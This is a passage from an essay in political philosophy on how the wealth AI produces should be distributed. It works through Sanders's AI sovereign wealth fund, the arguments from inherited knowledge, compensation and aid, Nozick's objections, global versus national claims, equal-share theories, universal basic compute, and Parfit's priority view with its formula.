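But neither inherited knowledge nor developers could have produced AI alone. If their joint product is worth 100, each could be credited with the full 100, because removing either leaves nothing. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method avoids this double counting. It takes every order in which the contributors could be added, credits each with the value it adds at that point, and averages the results. With inherited knowledge and a single developer, whichever is added second adds the full 100. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 50. This happens to match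 the half that Sanders wants, though he doesn't argue for it this way.

With five developers who could replace one another, the split is more uneven. The knowledge loses the credit only when it arrives before all five developers, which happens in one-sixth of the possible orders, so it gets about 83 and the developers get about 3.3 each.

This calculation assigns knowledge a share as if it could bargain for one, but nobody could ever have withheld arithmetic. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, quoted by the Mises Institute, thought it was double-counting to give "society" a share on top of what its individual members earn. If he is right, the 83 belongs to no one. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the surplus they create partly answers Rothbard, because it implies that the people who built up the knowledge received little of its value. But the rest mostly went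 to everyone who used their inventions, so the public has already received much of its inheritance.

#### Houses and refrigerators

The law professor Ilya Somin objects in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the argument would justify confiscating almost anything. He points out that houses, phones, refrigerators and his own writings on democracy also depend on accumulated knowledge. Alperovitz and Daly would accept most of this, since their argument is about the whole economy. They propose, for example, a 2% annual tax on the wealth of the richest 5% of American households.

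Somin's objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to tax AI alone. Developers copy humanity's writing directly into the training process, whereas a refrigerator maker only applies some physics. But this is a difference of degree, and it best supports a complaint on behalf of the people whose writing the developers copied. The inheritance argument seems to support taxing large fortunes in general, including those from AI, better than a special tax on AI companies.

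Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, rejects even the general version. Among other things, she accuses Alperovitz and Daly of confusion about gifts. If earlier generations gave their knowledge to everyone, it is not obvious why people who used it well should owe anything to those who didn't.

### Compensation for data and lost work

Sanders also writes that AI companies have "essentially" stolen the work of writers, artists and scientists. This argument is separate from the one about inheritance, although he runs them together. It has three premises: using someone's work without permission wrongs them, anyone who wrongs another person owes them compensation, and AI developers used people's work without permission. People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that defends his plan, restates his point as a claim to compensation for an input that the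 companies didn't produce.

But compensation should go to the people whose work the companies used, roughly in proportion to how much each was wronged. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion words and set aside $100 billion for the people who wrote them, or one cent per word. A novelist with a million words in the collection would get $10,000. Someone who had posted 10,000 words on a forum would get $100, and someone who had never written anything online would get nothing.

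An equal payment to everyone is therefore a poor way to compensate authors. Somin argues that they should sue for damages, because a government fund would only move the illegal profit from the companies to the state. This seems right for professional writers, but lawsuits don't work for people whose contributions are worth a few dollars. Sanders has those people in mind too. On a call with Fortune (2026) and other reporters, he mentioned every tweet and email people send. A flat payment might be roughly fair to small contributors, since tracing each person's contribution would cost more than the payment.

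The argument about lost work has two premises: AI makes some workers worse off, and those who gain from a change should compensate those who lose by it. Neither premise requires that anyone has taken anything, but the second is doubtful. When a new restaurant draws away half the customers of the old one across the street, few people think it owes the old owner anything.

Defenders can reply that AI is different because of its scale. A cook whose restaurant closes can look for work in another, but someone whose whole occupation disappears may have no similar job to look for. Paine held that civilization shouldn't leave anyone worse off than they would have been without it. His principle supports a weaker version of the claim, in which AI developers and users wouldn't owe workers for every lost contract, but society would owe something to anyone whom AI left permanently worse off.

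Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That is a fair point against those executives, but it doesn't show that their predictions are right or that half the stock is the right amount.

Full compensation for lost work would also have the drawback of restoring the inequality that existed before. A lawyer who lost $200,000 a year would get eight times as much as a cleaner who lost $25,000, and a person who had never found a job would get nothing. There also may not be enough money to pay everyone in full. In the earlier example of a firm that replaces a worker with a cheap tool, the firm's whole gain wouldn't cover the lost wages.

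### Help for people in want

The argument from aid doesn't depend on anything the developers did. Its best-known version is in Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argues that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Rich people can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, so they ought to give. He compares refusing to give with letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean.

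This applies to AI developers because they are rich, or may become so, but it applies equally to the heir to a shampoo fortune. More seriously, it may not give any particular person a claim. If a donor has enough money to help a million people and a hundred million need help, she does wrong by keeping the money, but none of the hundred million can say she owed it to them in particular. Paine avoided this argument, insisting that he was pleading for "not charity but a right".

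One reply is that each person in want has a claim on the rich as a group, which governments can turn into claims on particular rich people through taxes. Another is that a promise can give people a claim on the particular party that made it. If a company has promised to benefit all of humanity but can't afford to help everyone equally, the people in greatest want can base their claim on both the promise and their need.

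Treating the benefits as aid supports the needs reading, because aid directs money to people who lack something essential and gives them enough to get it. Once everyone has enough, nobody has any further claim to aid, however rich the developers become.

| Ground | Who has a claim | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Everyone the promise covers | Whatever its words mean |
| Common inheritance | Everyone who shares the inheritance | Equal shares |
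| Compensation | People whose work developers used or AI displaced | In proportion to the wrong or the loss |
| Aid | People in want | Need |

None of the four grounds directly favours the priority reading. Giving more weight to the worse off is a rule for dividing money, and it needs one of these grounds, or another, to establish that there is anything to divide.

### Nozick's case against any share

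The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that most questions of the form "who should get how much?" are mistaken. His entitlement theory, set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), holds that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without violating anyone's rights, or received by sale or gift from someone who was entitled to it. If every step was just, so is the outcome, however unequal. Nozick imagined a million basketball fans each paying 25 cents extra to see the star Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, but nobody can complain, because the fans all chose to pay. A defender of AI companies could make the same argument about subscribers who pay $20 a month for a chatbot.

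Nozick also anticipated the inheritance argument in a passage that the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes. He imagines that a neighbourhood sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day a year to entertain the others. A man who has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days doesn't have to take his turn, because he never agreed to the scheme. Nozick argues that people similarly benefit from institutions and language that their ancestors created, but that this doesn't create a "general floating debt" that society can collect.

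The Mises Institute overstates Nozick's argument, at least for AI, when it treats it as a demolition of one of the main justifications for the welfare state. The man in the example only opens his window now and then to listen. AI developers collected the text to build a product, more like a neighbour who records the broadcasts and sells them. Nozick could answer that selling free broadcasts is fine as long as nobody had rights in them. But the dispute would then be about what rights people have in their writing, which the example does not settle.

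Nozick's theory rejects compulsory sharing on the grounds of inheritance or aid, but it accepts the other two of the four grounds. Its principle of rectification requires people who took something unjustly to make up for it, so authors whose rights a developer violated would have a claim. And because the theory is built on voluntary agreements, it allows a company to bind itself by promising.

Workers who lose their jobs would get much less from it. Nozick held that nobody may take unowned things if this leaves others worse off than they would have been without such ownership. But he thought that a researcher who synthesizes a new medicine from plentiful chemicals may refuse to sell it, because others are no worse off than if he hadn't invented it. An AI developer could give the same reason for refusing people access, though not to people whose jobs its product had destroyed. Even so, Nozick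 would have regarded most such losses as the ordinary result of competition.

Nozick was also writing about what a state may force people to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he described several layers of ethics in a later book and held that societies may compel only the first, respect for people's rights. Someone who accepts this could consistently hold that a rich AI company ought to give money away but should not be forced to.

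Many people defend large fortunes by arguing that their owners deserve them. Desert differs from entitlement, since a lottery winner is entitled to her prize without deserving it. Developers have a good claim to deserve pay for their skill and effort, and investors some reward for risk, but it is hard to argue that they deserve the whole value of the companies. Anthropic's existing shares gained nearly $200 billion in value on their first day of trading, and nobody could have deserved that gain for work done that day. Defenders of desert would have to argue that the gain rewarded years of earlier work and that the stock market can measure, even roughly, what that work deserved.

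### All of humanity, or fellow citizens

"All of humanity" includes at least everyone alive, and so does any claim based on a share in humanity's knowledge. Yet Sen. Bernie Sanders moves from humanity to Americans within a single article. His bill would create a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. All of that money would go to Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Divided among everyone in the world, the same $350 billion would come to about $42 each.

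OpenAI made a similar move in its April 2026 policy paper. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes passages in which the company says it wants superintelligence to benefit "everyone" but proposes a public wealth fund that would give a stake to "every citizen".

The older writers weren't consistent about who is included either. In *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty*, George argues that every human being has an equal right to the use of the earth. In *Land and People*, he supposes that the land of Scotland belongs to the Scottish people and not to outsiders. Paine wrote that his principle wasn't meant for any one country, though each country would have its own fund. He offered £100 to a French fund and £100 to an English one, despite owning no property in France.

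A national fund is easier to justify for land than for AI, because every country has land but few have a leading AI company. If every government taxed its own AI developers and paid its own citizens, Americans would do very well and most Nigerians would get nothing, although Nigerians have as strong a claim as anyone to shared knowledge such as arithmetic. If most of a rich country's income comes from social capital, as Simon estimates, then most of the income difference between an American and a Nigerian comes from where they were born, which seems a further reason to share across borders.

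#### The cosmopolitan case

Cosmopolitans hold that principles of justice apply to individuals everywhere. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz started from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls thought they would allow inequality only if it helped the worst-off group. Beitz argued that people who also didn't know their country would want to share natural resources, because nobody deserves to have been born in a country rich in them. He added that trade and investment had tied countries into a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's principle for the worst-off should apply worldwide.

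AI fits this second argument quite well. American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on text and customers from almost everywhere. But a farmer who is offline hardly takes part in this cooperation, and if claims depend on it, she may have none. Beitz later stopped relying on cooperation and argued that people's moral capacities were enough to include them.

Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), tried to persuade people who reject duties of aid but accept a duty not to harm. He argued that rich countries impose global rules on trade, property and lending that foreseeably keep people poor, and that feasible alternative rules would leave far fewer people poor. In his view, rich countries therefore owe poor people compensation. One of his proposals was a Global Resources Dividend, under which a fund for the world's poorest people would receive a small part of the value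 of the natural resources that countries use or sell. He thought that about 1% of world income, then around $300 billion a year, would be enough to make a great difference.

His argument would apply to AI if the rules that protect developers' models and chips made poor countries poorer or kept them from gaining much. It would be weaker if AI made rich countries richer and left everyone else as they were.

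#### The case for fellow citizens first

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe one another economic justice because they share a state. A state forces its citizens to obey rules that it makes in their name, so it has to justify to each of them the inequalities those rules produce. No world government imposes such rules on everyone, so on Nagel's view there is no duty to limit inequality between an American and a Nigerian. He did think that people owe help to those in extreme deprivation, whatever their citizenship.

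Critics reply that states also coerce outsiders. The United States decides who may cross its border and which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, without asking the people affected. Nagel's distinction depends on the idea that a state acts in the name of its own citizens but not of foreigners. That difference is real, but it seems strange for a government to owe people less justification because it never gave them a vote.

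David Miller's case, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), depends more on nationality. He argues that members of a nation have special duties to one another, somewhat as members of a family do, and that self-governing nations are responsible for the results of their choices. If two equally rich countries make different choices about saving, and one is twice as rich fifty years later, then in his view the other has no claim to half the difference. Like Nagel, he accepts a global minimum, under which everyone has a claim to the conditions of a decent life.

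Responsibility of this kind only partly explains which countries have AI companies. Americans chose to invest in universities and research, and that helped. But no decision Nigerians made in 1990 could plausibly have led to OpenAI being founded in Lagos.

#### What this implies for companies and states

Nagel and Miller both ask what people owe to foreigners who have no special claim on them. A promise creates such a claim. A man who promises $100 to a stranger in Peru can't keep his word by paying his neighbour, even if he would otherwise have owed the neighbour more. Insofar as OpenAI's pledge is a promise, the company can't use the special duties citizens owe each other as a reason to leave out foreigners. A fund for Americans could fulfil the pledge to at most 4% of the people the pledge covers, and the company would still owe something to the rest.

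A state that has promised humanity nothing has more freedom. If Nagel or Miller is right, the American government may spend most of its AI revenue on Americans, as long as it also does its part to relieve severe poverty abroad. If Beitz is right, it may not, and if Pogge is right, it may have to pay compensation first. But a state that justifies its tax by appealing to humanity's collective knowledge, as Sanders does, has given a reason that applies to Nigerians too. It would have a stronger argument if it appealed to the public research, courts and power grids that Americans paid for, which would support a national share but probably not one as large as half.

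The two duties can also compete for the same money. If the American government took half of OpenAI's stock for its citizens, the company would have only the other half left to keep a promise to everyone else.

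## Equal shares for everyone

On the equal-share reading, each of the n recipients of a pool worth T has a claim to T/n, regardless of income, health, country or effort. If everyone alive is a recipient, Sanders's $350 billion a year again comes to about $42 each.

The rule covers only the pool and leaves alone what people already have. Someone who wanted people to end up with equal *holdings* would divide the same money very differently. Suppose one person has $1,000, another has $100,000, and the pool is $20,000:

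| | Poorer person has | Richer person has | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 | 100 to 1 |
| After equal shares | $11,000 | $110,000 | $99,000 | 10 to 1 |
| After moving as close as possible to equal holdings | $21,000 | $100,000 | $79,000 | 4.8 to 1 |

Under equal holdings, the richer person would get nothing unless the pool exceeded $99,000.

Equal payments don't change the gap between two people, but they do shrink the ratio, and larger payments shrink it more. A payment of $42 to each of these two would lower the ratio only from 100 to 96. Whether that reduces inequality depends on how one measures it. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where the levels are 20 and 10. The ratios are the same, but he finds it hard to deny that the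 first is more unequal, because its gap is 1,000 rather than 10. If inequality is measured by the gap, equal shares do not reduce it.

Equal shares also differ from an equal opportunity to benefit. A lottery for the whole pool would give everyone the same chance, and an average of T/n, but one person would win everything. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, mentions lotteries as a fair way to allocate a good that nobody can divide, but money can be divided. A more generous kind of equal opportunity would give extra to people who start with worse prospects. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* argues that countries should pay into a global fund for the natural resources they take, but its co-authors disagree about whether to split the fund equally or use it to equalise people's opportunities for a good life.

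### Steiner and what nobody made

The philosopher Hillel Steiner gives the most rigorous argument for equal shares across the whole world. He is a left-libertarian, which means he thinks that people fully own themselves but that everyone has an equal claim to nature. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour and what they make with it.
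2. But nobody can make something from nothing. Every product goes back to natural resources that nobody made, so a title to the product is only as good as the title to those resources.
3. Everyone has a right to equal freedom, so anyone who takes natural resources must leave "enough and as good" for others, as John Locke put it.
4. Once people have taken everything, the only way to respect this is for owners to pay the value of their natural resources into a fund, and for everyone everywhere to get an equal portion.

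Steiner insists that the payment is redress, not help, because people who hold more than their share are keeping others out of something they would otherwise be free to use. The recipients therefore don't have to be poor or deserving.

The shares have to be in money because an oil field can't be physically divided into equal pieces for everyone. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown treats an equal share of the resources' monetary value as a practical way to carry out the more abstract principle, and says the principle's supporters should accept it if they can't find anything better.

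Applied to AI, this gives everyone a strong claim to a small amount. On Steiner's view, the models belong to whoever supplied the work of making them, or to whoever bought that work. Humanity's claim is to the value of what nobody made, which includes the land under the data centres, the minerals in the chips and the energy sources. If a data centre cost $10 billion and $200 million of that was for land and raw materials, humanity would have a claim to the $200 million, or about 2.4 cents per person. To reach anything like the sums in Sanders's bill, a defender of equal shares would have to count inherited knowledge as part of nature too, even though people made it.

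### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, asked in 1981 what it would mean for people who want different things to have equal shares. Brown (2010) explains his answer in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*. Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells to bid for the island's resources. The division is equal if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own, a condition he calls the envy test. One person may end up with a fishing beach and another with a vineyard, but each could have bid for the other's property and chose not to.

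The size of someone's share in this scheme depends on what other people would have paid for it. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, Dworkin calls this the "true measure" of the resources devoted to a person's life. If he is right, equal shares of AI's benefits should be equal in market value, and people should be free to exchange them for whatever they want. This favours giving people cash rather than a standard package of goods.

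The auction is a weaker argument for paying a banker and a cleaner the same amount. The islanders have nothing when they receive their clamshells. If some had arrived with chests of gold, equal numbers of shells wouldn't have made their bundles equal, and the others would still have envied them. The recipients of AI money already own very different amounts, so Dworkin's reasoning seems to support equal holdings at the start of life more than equal additions later. It supports T/n directly only if we consider the pool alone and ignore how people got the rest of their property.

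Dworkin didn't want to keep holdings equal after the initial division. If two islanders start with equal shares and one earns more by working harder, the other has no complaint, because the envy test compares effort as well as income.

### The highest sustainable income

*Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (Van Parijs 1991) defends an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone, rich or poor, whether or not they work. Van Parijs wants people to have real freedom to live as they choose, which requires money as well as rights. He argues that the payment should be the highest a society can sustain, because that gives the most freedom to someone with no other income. With Yannick Vanderborght, he later suggested about a quarter of a country's output per head, roughly $14,000 a year in the United States at the time.

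"Sustainable" matters because raising taxes can shrink the income being taxed. Suppose average income would be $60,000 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces it by $600. A 50% tax lowers average pre-tax income to $30,000 and funds $15,000 per person. An 80% tax lowers it to $12,000 and funds only $9,600 per person. Likewise, people who want the largest equal share from AI should not take all the profit if that would lead investors to build less.

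The best-known objection is that this would pay people to surf all day. John Rawls thought that surfers should find a way to support themselves. BIEN, a network of basic income supporters, describes a similar objection in a post that discusses the social policy scholar David Piachaud. The objection is that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. The second group already have their leisure, which they value at least as much as the wage they turned down.

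Van Parijs can answer that much of the money isn't anyone's reward for working. Some of it comes from natural resources and inheritances, and even part of a good salary is a gift if many other people would gladly do the same job for less. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, reports the argument that it is illiberal to make people work for their share of "gift-like resources", since this favours one way of life over others. The surfer has a weak claim to a nurse's overtime pay but a much better one to economic rent from AI. And if machines did most paid work, few people would need his labour.

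### When nobody has a better claim

One can defend equal shares without a theory of ownership or freedom. If a parent leaves a cake for four children without instructions, each child should probably get a quarter, and any child who wants more has to explain why. Parfit describes the same idea for publicly owned goods that are easy to divide. Unequal shares would make people suspect favouritism, so equality is the default and departing from it requires a moral reason.

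This presumption suits the AI pledges, which don't specify amounts. But any good reason overrides a default, and having nothing to eat seems like one. The presumption therefore rules out claims to a larger share that come without a reason, but it is a weak objection to the priority and needs readings, which are both based on reasons.

It may also create a weaker claim than it appears to. Parfit points out that if the only purpose of equal division is to avoid favouritism, an honest attempt that fails needs no correction. Suppose a fund tries to pay everyone, but a flood stops the money from reaching one province. The fund still owes that province if people have a right to their shares, but not if its only duty was to be impartial.

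### What a flat payment saves

Some people support equal payments because they want a system that is cheap and hard to abuse, and have no view about whether anyone is owed an equal share. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a discussion of Van Parijs's theory, a basic income costs much less to run than means-tested benefits, so more of the money can go to recipients.

As Brown describes Dworkin's proposals for people with low earning power, claimants would have to prove that they can't earn a given income, and governments that followed the model would need interviews, eligibility assessments and work or training requirements. By contrast, an official who pays everyone the same amount only has to know that a person exists and hasn't already been paid. People can't increase their payment by hiding income or bribing an official for a better assessment, and they don't lose it when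 they earn more.

These savings are smaller at a global scale. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and many have no bank account. If identifying and paying each person cost $5, it would take 12% of a $42 share. A fund could also avoid individual tests by paying everyone in the poorest countries and nobody elsewhere, so low cost alone doesn't favour equal shares for all of humanity.

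### Hard cases

A billionaire would get the same $42 as someone who is destitute. Including the world's roughly three thousand billionaires would cost everyone else less than a twentieth of a cent each, absurd as it looks. Including everyone who is comfortably off would cost much more, because there are far more of them. Without the richest tenth of humanity, everyone else's share would rise by 11%, and without the richest half, it would double. The rich have a claim to a share if it comes from common ownership, as Paine thought, and governments can recover the money through taxes. But if the claim comes from need, paying people who don't need the money is a waste.

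Disability is a harder problem. Suppose two people each get $1,000, but one has to spend $600 on a carer to be able to leave the house. That person can do less with an equal share. Dworkin proposes working out what insurance the islanders would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability, then collecting the premiums as taxes and paying out accordingly. The payments would no longer be equal, though everyone would have had equal protection beforehand. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* objects that someone with a generous payout could still envy people who can work, for their income and for the other benefits of having a job.

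Steiner keeps the payments equal and changes who pays for them. He rejects forcing able people to compensate disabled people, because that would be a claim on their labour. But he counts the genetic information that parents pass on as a natural resource, so parents would pay a tax on its value. Parents whose children have good genetic luck would pay more, and the difference would help other parents offset their children's disabilities. Such a tax would be difficult to set, and it wouldn't help someone whose disability comes from a car crash. An AI fund wouldn't be collecting it either, so in practice strict equal shares would leave most disabled people with less than others.

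Children count among "all of humanity", but they can't manage money. If parents receive their children's shares, a couple with four children gets three times as much as a couple with none, and some parents will spend the children's money on themselves. In *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (1987), Steiner considers a single payment when each person comes of age. This fits his theory of rights, in which a right belongs to whoever can enforce or waive it. But children who died before then would get nothing. Another solution is to hold children's shares in trust, so that someone due $42 a year from birth would have $756 plus interest at 18. Leaving children out would raise adults' shares by about 40%, since roughly three in ten people are under 18.

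Whether prisoners should receive a share depends on why people are owed one. If people own their shares, prisoners should keep theirs, just as they would keep a house, although a court could order them to pay it to their victims. If the payment is a benefit of taking part in society, a government has a stronger case for suspending it.

Equal dollar payments would buy more where prices are low. *Justifying Basic Income* notes that Van Parijs would pay the same amount in London as in the Orkney Islands, where living is cheaper, because the same sum everywhere gives people the most freedom to decide where to live. That reason works within Britain but not across the world, since a family in Lagos can't easily move to Zurich. Even so, adjusting for prices would make things worse, because a fund would have to pay more in countries with high prices, most of which are rich. Equal dollars also fit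 Dworkin's idea that the size of a share is what others would have paid for it.

### The levelling-down objection

People who value equality face a famous objection, which Lang's *Levelling down revisited* traces to Parfit. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, then bringing the better-off down would be in one way better, even if nobody gained. Temkin illustrates this with a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding everyone else would make that world more equal, but most people find it abominable to suggest that this would improve it in any respect.

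Temkin accepts the implication. He argues that the objection depends on the assumption that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He rejects this because justice can matter even when it benefits nobody. Many people, for example, would think it unfair for the wicked to do better than the good, even if this harmed nobody. He doesn't recommend blindness, because other values can easily outweigh equality.

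This objection applies fully to equal holdings, because burning down a rich man's house brings his holdings closer to everyone else's. But it wouldn't increase anyone's T/n, so an equal-share fund would have no reason to do it. Most defenders of equal shares also don't hold the belief the objection targets, that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit distinguishes people who hold that belief from people who want equality for another reason, such as a right to equal shares, and only the former have to say that there is something good about universal blindness.

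A strict rule of equal shares can forbid an arrangement that would leave everyone better off. Suppose dividing the pool equally gives everyone $100, but letting engineers have more would lead them to build better systems, so that they received $150 and everyone else $110. The best answer is probably that people can waive their claim to an equal share. Those offered $110 instead of $100 would probably accept, unless they cared about the gap itself.

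### Universal basic compute

Altman has suggested distributing the equal share as computing power. He had previously supported an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In May 2024 he told the All-In podcast that he now wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, everybody would get a slice of the computing power of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model, and could use, resell or donate it. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as saying each person would own "part of the productivity". He did not say how large the slice would be, and TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

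He returned to the idea in a July 2025 conversation with the comedian Theo Von. According to a summary by TBPN Digest (2025), he proposed giving everyone an allowance of free tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and developers charge for. He also wanted people to own a stake in the value AI creates, so that their share would grow and they would feel part of the future in a way that a fixed monthly cheque doesn't allow. Hospodářské noviny's *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni*, a Czech report on an interview from 2026, describes the proposal as free access to computing power in place of money. Free access would be a much smaller promise than ownership, since people can't sell a service they are only allowed to use.

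Equal slices of computing power are at least technically possible. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats an argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power is easy to measure and to keep from people who haven't paid. But a handful of firms control the design and production of chips, so somebody would have to buy the slices from their owners or force them to give them up.

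#### With a right to resell

If people can resell their shares, universal basic compute is equivalent to a cash payment at the market price. Suppose everyone gets 100 hours a year and an hour sells for $2. A farmer who has no use for the hours sells them all for $200. A designer who needs 300 hours uses her own 100 and buys another 200 for $400. If each had received $200 in cash instead, the farmer would have had the same $200, and the designer would have spent hers on 100 hours and paid $400 for the other 200. In general, if the price is p and a total supply of C hours is split equally among n people, each share is worth pC/n, whether or not its owner uses it. In practice, people in remote places might get less because they would have to sell through middlemen.

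The risk is still different, because a slice of compute is worth less when the price falls, and Altman wants it to fall. In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference in Washington that he hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. If he succeeded, everyone could have plenty of AI, but the farmer could no longer sell his hours for anything.

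*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models how the rent on computing power could change as AI advances. In one version, people want only a fixed amount of what AI produces, and the rent falls from 64.28 to almost zero. In another, computing power puts a hard limit on output, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. An equal share of computing power would eventually be worth almost nothing in the first version and a great deal in the second. The model is simplified and its results are not forecasts, but they suggest that anyone who wants to give people a lasting income should be wary of tying it to one input.

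Shares in companies would spread the risk somewhat. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "universal basic capital", in which people get rights to capital income. In one proposal it covers, large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. If chips became cheap and the profits moved to companies that make medicines or robots, shareholders could still benefit.

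#### Without one

If the 100 hours are worth $5 to the farmer and $200 to the designer, a ban on resale leaves the farmer $195 worse off than if he could sell them for $200, and the hours may go unused. The loss would be greatest for people who are offline, because they couldn't use their shares at all.

There are still reasons to consider banning sales. Poor people might sell under pressure, especially if they could sell their slices for life rather than a year at a time, and a few companies might buy up most of the computing power. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that what citizens can contribute to collective decisions now depends on which model they can run. If so, some minimum access may be more like a vote, which people can't sell because a market in votes would let the rich buy elections. But an hour of computing usually just lets the buyer get more work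 done, rather than giving them power over everyone else as a bought vote would.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. The farmer could run the designer's tasks on his own account for a fee, and if the rules allowed donations, as Altman suggests, he could "donate" his hours and accept a gift in return. It would probably be better to reserve a small amount of computing power for each person's own use and let them sell the rest.

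## Priority to the worse off

Someone who doesn't care about inequality can still object to giving a billionaire the same $42 as everyone else, because a gain seems to matter more when it goes to someone who has very little. In his 1991 lecture, Parfit named this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

Parfit takes an example from Nagel in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to the city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, so utilitarians, who want the largest total benefit, would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though that child would gain less. On the priority view, the disabled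 child's gain gets extra weight, but a large enough gain for the healthy child could still outweigh it.

Parfit discusses only cases in which nobody deserves more than anyone else or has a special claim to the benefits, which limits how far his view applies to AI. If everyone already owns an equal share of the pool, as Steiner argues about natural resources, then giving a comfortable person's share to a poorer one overrides the first person's claim, and Parfit's view alone doesn't justify that. His view fits better where a developer has promised a pool to humanity without specifying who gets what.

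### How priority differs from similar views

Egalitarians compare people with one another, but on the priority view only each person's own level of well-being matters. Parfit's analogy is with people high on a mountain, who would struggle to breathe just as much if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a hungry person's need for a meal is equally urgent whether or not others are eating well. The view therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, since making the rich poorer does not in itself benefit anyone. It also applies worldwide without further argument, because the poverty of a farmer in Niger counts even if she has no connection with California.

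Rawls's difference principle is more extreme than the priority view because it counts only the worst-off group, rather than giving everyone some weight. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes it, social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Suppose three equally large groups are at levels 10, 12 and 100, and a policy can raise either the first group to 11 or the second to 50. The difference principle favours the small gain for the first group. The priority view favours the much larger gain for the second group, who are nearly as badly off, unless it gives very steep extra weight to the worse off.

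Priority is also separate from the fact that money does less for the rich. A utilitarian would give $100 to a poor family rather than a rich one for that reason alone. The priority view adds that a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to a worse-off person. Parfit points out that the fact about money has exceptions, but that the moral principle has none if it is right. Computing power could be an exception. A utilitarian might therefore give an extra hour of it to a trading firm rather than a subsistence farmer when a prioritarian would not.

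It is less clear who counts as worse off. A medical student living on $15,000 is poor this year but may be rich over her lifetime. Nagel and Rawls compare whole lives, and Parfit lists people's current position as an alternative. Most of the world's poor are probably worse off by both measures, but a fund that chose recipients only by this year's income would also pay many medical students who will later earn high incomes.

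### The formula

To calculate anything, one needs a number for each person's well-being, written w. The priority view then recommends whichever division maximises the sum

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g rises with w, but more and more slowly. A common choice is to set the value of one extra unit of well-being at w^(−γ), where γ is the priority weight. This makes g(w) equal to w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or to the natural logarithm of w when γ is exactly 1.

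If one person is twice as well off as another, a unit of benefit to the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much. That is twice as much when γ = 1 and four times as much when γ = 2. When γ = 0, everyone's benefits count equally, as in utilitarianism.

The formula applies to well-being, not money. Suppose well-being is the square root of income, so that someone on $40,000 is twice as well off as someone on $10,000. An extra dollar then does twice as much good for the poorer person, and with γ = 1 each unit of that good also counts double. The dollar therefore counts four times as much, with one doubling due to the diminishing benefit of extra income and the other to the moral priority given to the worse off. For simplicity, the examples below measure well-being by income, so that a dollar is the same benefit to everyone.

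### Why the weight often makes no difference

Under the priority view, every positive value of γ leads to exactly the same payments when money divides freely, costs the same to deliver to everyone and does everyone the same good. In those conditions, one can apply the view without first choosing a particular positive value for γ.

Suppose four people have $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $100,000, and the pool is $3,000. If a division gives money to someone who ends up with more than someone else, moving a little of that money to the poorer person would improve the result, because w^(−γ) is larger when w is smaller. This holds whether γ is 0.01 or 100. In the best division, therefore, everyone who gets money ends up with the same amount, L, and everyone who gets nothing already has at least L.

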